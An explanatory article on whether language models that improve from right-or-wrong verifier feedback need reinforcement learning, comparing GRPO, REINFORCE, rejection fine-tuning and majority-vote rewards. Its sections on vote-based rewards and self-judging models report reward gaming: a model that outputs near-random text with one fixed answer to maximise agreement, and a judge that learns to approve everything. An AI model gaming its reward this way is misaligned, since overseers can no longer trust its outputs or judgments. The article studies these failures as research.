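# Does self-improvement of language models from right-or-wrong feedback require reinforcement learning?

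## How a right-or-wrong signal can train a language model

A language model can get better at mathematics or programming by training on its own answers. The model generates several answers to a question, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training then makes answers like the right ones more probable. This requires no worked solutions. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that one model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during such training.

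Some researchers dispute that the method depends on reinforcement learning, even though the term is in its name. They argue that supervised learning, an older technique, could do the same work. Understanding the dispute requires a little mathematics, because it concerns how each technique uses a mark of right or wrong.

### Answers as probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

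$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens already written, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that training changes. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Researchers in reinforcement learning call $\pi_\theta$ the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers.

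A language model run twice on the same question will generally give different answers, and one may be right and the other wrong. The goal of training is to raise the pass rate, which is the probability that a single sampled answer is right. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the right answers.

### What a verifier tells the trainer

A verifier is a program or model that scores an answer. The verifiers discussed here return 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In mathematics, the usual verifier is an answer key. DeepSeek's preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes asking the model to put its final answer in a box so that a simple rule can check it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that some verifiers use algebra software to recognize equivalent answers, such as ½ and 0.5. For programming, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of test cases.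 For formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in the checker's own language.

An answer key and a set of tests both check only the final result. A muddled derivation that happens to reach the right number gets a 1, and so does a program that passes the listed tests but would fail others. In mathematics, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually needs a reference answer, such as the final number, but does not need a reference solution showing the reasoning that leads to it.

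A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when right and wrong are equally likely. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) puts the useful information in $k$ marked answers at no more than $k \cdot H(R)$ bits, where $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about a single mark before it is seen. At a pass rate of one in four, $H(R)$ is about 0.81 bits, so eight marks carry at most about 6.5 bits. If the model always fails or always succeeds, the marks carry no information.

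Right-or-wrong marking also discards any differences in quality between answers that get the same mark. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the effect on a task of drawing a box around an object in a photograph, where the score is how well the box overlaps the true one. When training counted any overlap above 0.5 as right, the model's boxes reached an overlap of 0.75 on about 30% of images. That figure rose to about 63% with training on the full score, and also with right-or-wrong training that set the pass mark at 0.75. Sampling more boxes per image did not make up for a pass mark set too low, because the extra boxes were marked just as coarsely.

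### The loop

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, observe that the algorithms in this field nearly all follow one recipe:

1. Choose a question, or in practice a batch of them.
2. Have the current model generate several answers to each.
3. Mark every answer.
4. Update the model using the questions, answers and marks, then start again with the updated model.

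The number of answers sampled per question varies considerably. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes sampling 64. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) sampled eight for each of 1,024 questions, so they had to generate and mark 8,192 answers in each round.

The loop can only train on answers the model already produces now and then. Davis and Recht point out that refining the update rule won't help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a right answer. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, describes the same problem from experience. Every attempt scores zero, so the model learns nothing, while generating the attempts uses as much compute as usual. Verma's remedy is to train on some worked examples first. This limit applies to every method below, and the methods differ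 only in the fourth step.

### Supervised learning: raise the probability of given texts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a set of questions paired with target texts and adjusts the model to make those texts more probable. *Select and Improve* (2026) states the objective in its standard form:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the trainer can treat each token as a separate prediction problem. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of text $y$ fastest. Statisticians call moving the parameters in this direction maximum-likelihood training.

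The target texts are usually demonstrations, meaning that people or another model wrote them, but the sum in the formula can run over any pairs the trainer chooses.

### Reinforcement learning: raise the expected reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward $R(x,y)$ and no target texts. It maximises the average reward of the answers that the model itself generates:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

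With marks of 0 and 1, this average is simply the pass rate.

Training a neural network normally means working backwards from the score to calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would alter it. A right-or-wrong signal makes this difficult because the verifier, an outside program that returns 0 or 1, doesn't show which small change to the text would have turned one into the other. More generally, *NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that the reward can be any function, with an unknown gradient.

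The way round it is to notice that the parameters never touch the verdict on a given text. They change only how probable the text is. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, two lines are enough:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

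This is the score-function identity, also called the log-derivative trick. Its right-hand side is an average over the model's own answers, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling a few. In that average, the verdict on each answer multiplies the same gradient that supervised learning uses.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies the identity directly. It samples an answer, then moves the parameters along

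$$\left(R(x,y)-b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward. Methods of this kind go by the name of policy gradient, and the weight in front of the gradient is the advantage. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, explains why subtracting a baseline is legitimate. The probabilities of all answers must add up to one, so the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages out to zero, and a constant multiple of it leaves the expected update alone while making individual updates less noisy.

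The baseline also lets REINFORCE learn from wrong answers. With marks of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong answers have weight zero, so REINFORCE trains only on right answers. Subtracting a baseline gives wrong answers a negative weight, so the update lowers their probability. Marks of +1 and −1, which Zhu and colleagues use, are equivalent to marks of 1 and 0 with a fixed baseline of one half and double the step size.

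Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, takes its baseline from the other answers to the same question. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimated the baseline with a second neural network about as large as the model in training, and GRPO does without it. GRPO keeps PPO's safeguard for the case where a trainer makes several updates on one batch of answers. It tracks how far each token's probability has moved since the model generated the batch, and it stops pushing a token that has already moved past a set limit in the intended direction.

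### Eight answers to one question

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The right answer is 47. The model generates eight answers, and two of them are 47. Four are 53, the result of adding the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, which counts the multiples of 15 twice. The other two are wrong for other reasons. The estimated pass rate is 2/8, or 0.25.

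Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) keeps the two right answers, deletes the six wrong ones and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the two it kept. If one of the two reached 47 by a faulty argument, it stays in the training data. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called RAFT with these same steps: sample, filter, then maximise log-likelihood.

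GRPO uses all eight answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. For a pass rate $p$ in the group, Chen and colleagues write these advantages as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for right answers and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for wrong ones.

| Method | Weight on each of the 2 right answers | Weight on each of the 6 wrong answers |
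|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE, group average as baseline | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact GRPO figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by seven instead of eight in that calculation gives +1.62 and −0.54. When all eight answers get the same mark, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The numerator is also zero, so the model learns nothing from that group under GRPO. With rejection fine-tuning, the model also learns nothing when all eight answers are wrong, but it trains on all eight when they are right.

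A negative weight makes an answer less likely but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Making answers that end in 53 less likely frees some probability, which may go to answers that end in 47 or in some third number.

### The belief in dispute

Comparisons between "supervised" and "reinforcement" training often change more than the update rule. Morris and colleagues trained a model on school-level word problems, adjusting only 13 parameters. Its score rose from 76% to 91% with GRPO and to 83% with supervised fine-tuning. But the supervised runs used solutions that the model had not generated, and Morris and colleagues say that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. The result is evidence against learning from demonstrations through a very small adapter, but it does not show how well rejection fine-tuning would have done.

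A widespread belief about self-improvement confuses the same two things. On this view, supervised learning needs reference answers from someone more capable than the model and cannot learn from mistakes, so only reinforcement learning lets a model improve on its own. Verma makes the first claim, arguing that a model trained to imitate can at best match its demonstrator and that reward removes this limit. Guo and colleagues likewise describe human examples as a cap on performance. Chen and colleagues reject the "prevailing notion" that self-improvement requires reinforcement learning, and offer a likelihood-based method that trains on both right and wrong answers. Xiong and colleagues found that discarding the wrong answers hurts performance much less than people commonly suppose.

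## What counts as self-improvement

The belief that Chen and colleagues dispute is hard to test until someone fixes what "self-improvement" means. Some researchers use the word for a model that trains on its own answers, others for a model that also marks them. Five conditions turn up in the literature, and few authors impose all of them:

- Own answers: the model in training writes the texts it trains on.
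- No teacher: neither a person nor a stronger model supplies worked solutions.
- Own verdict: the model itself decides which of its answers are good, without an answer key, a test suite or an outside judge.
- Lasting gain: the improvement ends up in the parameters, so the model does better afterwards without extra help.
- Repeatability: running the loop again on the improved model brings further gains.

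Most of the disagreement is over whether the model must judge its own work for the process to count as self-improvement. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) require this. They argue that superhuman performance will eventually require training on problems whose answers people don't know, so the model will have to judge its own answers. Chen and colleagues use a verifier instead.

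### A majority vote in place of an answer key

A supervised method met the own-verdict condition as early as 2022, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues). PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, wrote 32 step-by-step solutions to each training question. A program treated the most common final answer as correct and kept every solution that ended in it. The researchers then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the kept solutions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Unlike STaR, a similar method from the same year, this method did not use the answers to the training questions, though people did write the few worked examples in the model's prompts.

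Both of those scores come from voting over several solutions at test time. Before fine-tuning, voting had already raised the model's score from 56.5% to 74.4%. After fine-tuning, a single solution did about as well as voting had before, and better on some tasks. Fine-tuning had stored in the parameters much of the improvement that previously required the extra computation of voting.

Voting works because a problem of this kind has one right answer and many wrong ones, so wrong solutions tend to give different answers. On the GSM8K training questions, Huang, Gu and colleagues found that the more solutions agreed on an answer, the more likely it was to be right. When a wrong answer won the vote, usually few solutions had reached it, so it added little bad data.

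The method fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. In the counting question above, half of the samples gave the wrong answer, 53, so a vote picks it. Fine-tuning would then train the model on four solutions with the double-counting error and leave out both correct solutions.

### Sharpening

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model cannot create new information by processing its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that training without outside information can still help, because the useful information is already in the model but hard to get out by sampling. A model can quickly compute the probability of any answer it is given, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time.

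They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards answers it is more certain of. Certainty here means a self-reward $r_{\text{self}}$, computed from the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ alone, and a sharpened model approximately returns the answer that maximises it:

$$\hat\pi(x)\approx\arg\max_y\; r_{\text{self}}(y\mid x;\pi_{\text{base}})$$

A majority vote fits this scheme, with the total probability of a final answer as the self-reward. For their theorems the researchers chose something simpler, the log-probability of the whole text, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$. Write $y^\star(x)$ for the text that the original model finds most probable. A model $\hat\pi$ is then $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

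$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\left[\hat\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\right]\ge 1-\epsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions. With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the model must put at least 90% of its probability on the original model's favourite text, for at least 95% of questions.

This definition does not include correctness. Sharpening makes a model more accurate only if the texts it scores highest are better than those it typically produces, and whether they are is an empirical question.

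How hard sharpening is depends on how often the original model already produces its favourite text. The coverage coefficient measures this:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the favourite text has probability 1/200 on every question, the coefficient is 200, and the model needs 200 samples on average to write it once. The main lower bound covers every algorithm that can only draw samples from the original model and read off their probabilities. For a worst-case class $\Pi$ of models whose coverage coefficients are at most about $C$, any such algorithm needs a number of samples $m$ of at least the order

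$$m\gtrsim\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

Supervised fine-tuning comes close to this limit. The supervised algorithm draws $N$ texts per question, keeps the one that the original model rates most probable, and fine-tunes on it. If the model class is rich enough to represent the distribution of the kept texts, the algorithm succeeds with probability at least $1-\rho$ using

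$$m=O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples. For a fixed $\delta$ this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. A fixed $\delta$ is enough in practice: once a single text holds more than half the probability, greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, is certain to produce it.

The second algorithm uses reinforcement learning to maximise the same self-reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model. The exact solution is $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$, which amplifies the model's existing preferences. With $\beta=1$ it squares every probability and rescales, so two texts at 0.6 and 0.4 move to about 0.69 and 0.31. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of the most likely text approaches 1. Huang, Block and colleagues call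 this RLHF-sharpening, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, although it uses no human feedback.

Reinforcement learning has no proven advantage when it trains on a fixed batch of texts from the original model. Its guarantee is somewhat weaker, because it requires a clear margin between the top-ranked text and the second, as well as a stricter form of coverage. It gains an advantage when it explores, generating new texts as it learns and receiving a bonus for unfamiliar ones. The guarantee then no longer depends on coverage. For a simple class of models with $d$ parameters, the number of samples it needs grows polynomially in $d$, while the supervised algorithm can need exponentially many.

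This is the strongest theoretical point in favour of reinforcement learning under a strict definition of self-improvement, but it concerns only the number of samples needed. The benefit comes from exploration, since maximising the same reward on a fixed batch does not provide it. The researchers call the example stylised, and their training experiments used only the supervised algorithm. With 50 samples per question, that algorithm raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, about 19% above greedy decoding on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the gain on GSM8K was under 2%.

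### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, asked how one could tell in advance whether a model is able to improve itself. Their measure is the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the pass rate of a model $f$, and let a verifier $g$, here a model asked to judge answers, give each one a score $\hat u_g$. A function $w$ turns scores into weights, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the distribution of $f$'s answers after reweighting. The gap is

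$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f)$$

and self-improvement is the case where $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If the verifier simply accepts or rejects, the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all of them. Suppose the model in the counting example checks its eight answers and accepts both 47s and two of the 53s. Half the accepted answers are right, against a quarter overall, so the gap is 25 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room left for improvement, which is 75 points, and comes to one third.

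A positive gap does not by itself guarantee improvement, because the model still has to learn to imitate the filtered answers. If it falls short by $\epsilon_{\text{update}}$, the guaranteed gain is the gap minus $\epsilon_{\text{update}}$. Weighting answers by a cutoff on the score corresponds to rejection fine-tuning, and weighting them by $e^{\hat u/\beta}$ corresponds to reinforcement learning with a drift penalty.

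The experiments covered models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families without post-training. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged all of them. When models had to justify their scores in writing, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that compute. The smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, had gaps of zero or less under nearly every way of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. Strengthening only the verifier widened the gap, while strengthening only the generator narrowed it, because a stronger generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

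The gain from filtering depended as much on the task as on the size of the model. On trivia questions the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, but filtering added less than one point at any size. A model that cannot recall a fact is apparently no better at recognising it. On small sudoku puzzles only the largest models benefited, even though checking a grid is easy. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and filtering added 17 points, but it added almost nothing for models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

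Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for Qwen-1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, at about the same rate for each. The 7B and 14B models also improved more in the first round than their gap could account for. Song and colleagues attributed the extra gain to formatting, since fine-tuning had taught the models to put answers where the grading program looked for them. Part of a rise in a benchmark score can therefore come from better formatting rather than better mathematics.

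### The looser sense in NFT

In *NFT*, the model writes its own answers and sees no worked solutions, which fits the paper's phrase "no external teachers". But Chen and colleagues train on DAPO-Math-17k, a public set of mathematics questions that includes the correct answers, all whole numbers.

An answer key adds new information with every batch, which explains where the improvement comes from. It also gives the answer 53 a mark of 0 however often the model writes it.

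The paper's wording changed between versions. The preprint's abstract credits reinforcement learning with enabling "self-improvement through binary verifier signals". In the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chen and colleagues replaced that phrase with "verification-driven training", which is more exact because it leaves open who does the verifying. The published version keeps the word "self-improvement" in the sentence rejecting the "prevailing notion".

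### Votes as rewards

In 2025 researchers began to use majority votes as the reward in reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the questions from the test used to evaluate them, without the answers. The model wrote 64 answers to each question, the most common final answer was treated as correct, and GRPO trained the model on 32 of the 64. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. Other results were mixed. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on the same test, Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

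Votes on AIME problems help even though they are often wrong. At the start of training, the vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the marks were correct. When the vote is wrong, an answer that differs from it is usually wrong too, so a mark of 0 is correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the right answer is 47, and eight answers include 47 once, 53 twice and five other numbers once each. The vote picks 53, so the two 53s and the 47 get the wrong marks, but the other five answers correctly get 0.

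The verifier's 92% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the model is right only 12.9% of the time and a verifier that rejected every answer would be about 87% accurate. The model would learn nothing from such a verifier. The usefulness of the feedback depends on whether the few answers marked 1 are correct.

The trained models also became more accurate than the original models' majority vote. On one set of competition problems, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored on average more than 20 points above the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues regard that original vote as the ceiling for older, supervised self-training, and credit the result to online learning from fresh samples and to reinforcement learning. But online learning doesn't require reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning can also draw fresh samples from the updated model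 in every round. Huang, Gu and colleagues had also already reported single answers that beat the original vote on some tasks using supervised fine-tuning.

Longer training runs show that the vote rewards agreement even when the answer is wrong. Shafayat and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes over 32 answers and another on true answers. On two of three question sets, the vote-trained model matched the other model's best score. On the third and hardest, it reached about 75% of the other model's final performance, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. Its reward jumped as its accuracy fell. By the end, it was writing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost any question, which maximized agreement among its answers.

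Other papers report the same problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that calculated 68.4 grams in a chemistry problem but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated physics problem. All the samples agreed, so they all earned full reward. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), voting accuracy fell sharply for three Qwen models trained this way. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a proof that the reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards one, whether or not that answer is correct. In the counting example, GRPO with a vote gives each answer of 53 an advantage of +1 and every other answer −1, including the two correct ones.

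A larger sample would not help in that example. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of error. In the first, the answer the model gives most often is right but loses the vote by chance in a small sample, so drawing more answers helps. In the second, the model's most common answer is wrong, and drawing more answers makes the vote more likely to pick it.

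Researchers have proposed several remedies. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise relies on marking unlikely answers as wrong. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when. That works, but it means the method needs an answer key again. As of October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still described the conditions under which training without labels works as unsettled, and noted that some reported gains may come from test problems leaking into the training data.

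### Models that judge in words

A vote needs final answers that a program can match exactly, so it suits arithmetic and multiple-choice questions but not essays. A model can instead read an answer and judge it. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had one model write responses to detailed instructions and check them against a list of requirements. When nothing kept the judge's standards from drifting, the model's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The model had learned to approve almost everything, a failure they call "always-yes collapse". Because the writer and the judge share parameters, training can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient.

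Adding labelled examples for the judge and a penalty for undue approval turned the loss into a gain, to 77.0%. With a separate, larger judge and a longer run, the same starting model reached 85.0%. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, also favour a separate judge. They reward answers to which a second model assigns high probability, on the grounds that a model scoring itself may only reinforce its own errors. Both separate-judge methods work without an answer key, but the feedback no longer comes from the model being trained.

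Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, tried to make the model a better judge. They reasoned that a model often can't find the flaw in its own solution until it sees a correct one. So they had a copy of the model criticise solutions while seeing a correct one, and trained the model to give the same criticism without seeing it. The trained judge then helped the model revise its work over up to 20 rounds. On science questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every earlier attempt, accuracy reached 21.0%, against 2.1% with an untrained judge. Supervised fine-tuning on the copy's criticism brought no gain, but training the judge to match the copy on text the judge itself had written did. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this difference to whose text the judge learned from, and make no general claim against supervised training.

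The improvement also carried over to the model's first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan took a model that had stopped improving with ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and trained it further using the judge's feedback. Its first-attempt pass rate on hard mathematics problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while the same amount of further ordinary training produced no improvement.

The model was "self-trained" only in a qualified sense, because the judge learned from reference solutions and the reward came from known final answers. When the model instead served as its own untrained judge, without reference solutions, first-attempt accuracy on the combined problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained judge. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on reference solutions, though both versions depended on the known final answers.

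### Putting the conditions to work

The table applies the five conditions to some common procedures.

| Procedure | Own answers | No teacher | Own verdict | Lasting gain | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning with an answer key | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, while new right answers keep appearing |
| GRPO with an answer key | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, while groups contain both right and wrong answers |
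| Majority-vote training, by fine-tuning or GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a time, with a risk of collapse |
| Distillation: fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions | No | No | No | Yes | Only while the teacher has more to teach |
| Picking the best of *n* answers by the model's own score, without training | No training answers | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Distillation isn't self-improvement under any definition, because another model writes the solutions. Picking the best of several answers improves what the user sees but doesn't change the model. Rejection fine-tuning with an answer key counts as self-improvement as Chen and colleagues use the term, but fails Shafayat and colleagues' stricter test. The same is true of GRPO with the same answer key.

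The five conditions concern who writes the answers, who judges them and what remains afterwards. None of them specifies an optimisation method. *Semantic Voting* (2025) recounts that researchers have likewise combined majority voting with different methods, first supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then GRPO. The definition of self-improvement therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning. The claim that reinforcement learning is necessary would have to rest on a broad definition of reinforcement learning, or on evidence that supervised methods do worse.

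## What counts as reinforcement learning

"Reinforcement learning" can mean a problem or a particular set of methods for solving it. The problem is to learn from scores on one's own actions without being told which action would have been right. The methods are mainly policy gradients, such as REINFORCE and GRPO, and value functions, which predict how much reward will follow from a given situation.

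A model trained on a verifier's scores generates its own answers, gets a score for each and is shown no worked solutions. This is the reinforcement learning problem, however the trainer uses the scores. "Reinforcement learning" can also mean a set of methods for solving that problem. Chen and colleagues dispute the belief that self-improvement from right-or-wrong feedback requires reinforcement learning. That belief is true by definition if the term means the problem, but it could be false if the term means the methods, because supervised fine-tuning might solve the same problem.

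### Scores instead of instructions

Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, a chapter that predates large language models, illustrate the problem with a person looking for a mobile phone signal. The person walks around watching the signal indicator, which shows how good the present spot is but not where the best spot is or which way to walk. In a supervised version of the task, someone would tell the person where reception is best in a number of example places.

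A supervised learner receives examples from a fixed distribution and aims to reproduce their outputs. A reinforcement learner determines its own data by choosing what to try, and it looks for whatever scores highest. Barto and Dietterich describe reinforcement learning as search combined with long-term memory, since the person also remembers good spots and later goes straight back to them. Rejection fine-tuning fits that description well because sampling does the searching and fine-tuning stores the results in the parameters.

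A designer can convert any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by turning the loss into a reward. The reverse is not possible in general, because a score does not specify the right action.

A right-or-wrong verifier is an unusual case because no answer can score higher than a 1. Barto and Dietterich contrast someone searching for a phone signal, who can't be sure that a strong signal is the strongest available without trying other places, with someone looking up a name in a telephone directory, who recognises the right entry on sight. A mark of 1 is more like finding the directory entry, so the trainer can use the accepted answer as a target text, much as if a teacher had supplied it. A mark of 0 is only a score and provides no such target. This difference helps explain why researchers can't agree on what to call methods that keep only the successes.

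### One algorithm, several labels

Researchers disagree about whether rejection fine-tuning counts as reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues call it "arguably the most basic RL algorithm for LLM post-training", but on the same page they contrast reinforcement learning with "SFT-like algorithms" that use only right answers, as rejection fine-tuning does. Chen and colleagues call it a "simple SL baseline", where SL means supervised learning.

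*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as a variant of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. It traces the method to expert iteration, introduced in the reinforcement learning literature in 2017, but derives it from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) classifies STaR and two similar methods as reward-weighted supervised fine-tuning. *Agent Q* (2024) calls the same family "reinforced fine-tuning", says that it uses standard supervised fine-tuning, and reports that it tends to do worse than "standard RL".

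None of these researchers disagrees about what the algorithm does. In the counting example, rejection fine-tuning gives the eight answers the same weights as REINFORCE without a baseline, and the two methods differ only in step size. In the versions that Davis and Recht analyse, REINFORCE divides the sum of the gradients by the total number of answers, eight, while rejection fine-tuning divides it by the number accepted, two, so its step on that question is four times as large.

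Davis and Recht write a single update that covers both algorithms and GRPO as well:

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters, $G$ is the number of sampled answers, $\eta$ is the step size and $w_i$ is the weight on answer $i$. The algorithms differ only in how they compute $w_i$ from the marks. Davis and Recht call this a "supervised learning update" and say that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model generates the outputs.

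Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go further and reclassify GRPO itself as filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. They drop its penalty for drifting from a reference model and assume that no token's probability has changed enough to reach GRPO's clipping limit. Because every token in an answer has the same advantage, the objective then splits into a weighted sum over the right answers and another over the wrong ones. In their experiments on GSM8K and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a version of this fine-tuning that used both right and wrong answers performed about as well as GRPO.

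This reduction is weakest at the sum over wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of given texts, whereas the update for a wrong answer such as 53 lowers that answer's probability. A log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit, so an objective that rewards lowering it may have no maximum. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues that methods that discard the wrong answers are stable because they avoid this problem. Calling GRPO supervised therefore stretches the term, unless someone can write a proper likelihood for the wrong answers, as Chen and colleagues set out to do with NFT.

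*Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) treats reinforcement learning as a joint search for a good policy and good data. Getting good data is the hard part, and ordinary supervised learning can then easily turn it into a good policy. On this account, people call rejection fine-tuning supervised because of how it updates the model, or reinforcement learning because of where its data came from.

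### Six possible marks of reinforcement learning

Defining reinforcement learning by its method requires a feature that reinforcement learning algorithms have and others lack. The table shows which of seven algorithms have each of six candidate features. Iterative DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model on pairs of its own answers, raising the log-probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

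| Algorithm | Objective written as expected reward | Current model's answers | Wrong answers used | Exploration | Separate credit for steps | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | No | No | No | None | No | No |
| Rejection fine-tuning, in rounds | No | Yes | No | Random sampling | No | No |
| REINFORCE, marks of 0 and 1, no baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Random sampling | No | No |
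| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Random sampling | No | No |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Random sampling | Yes | Yes |
| Iterative DPO | No | Yes | Yes | Random sampling | No | No |
| NFT | No | Yes | Yes | Random sampling | No | No |

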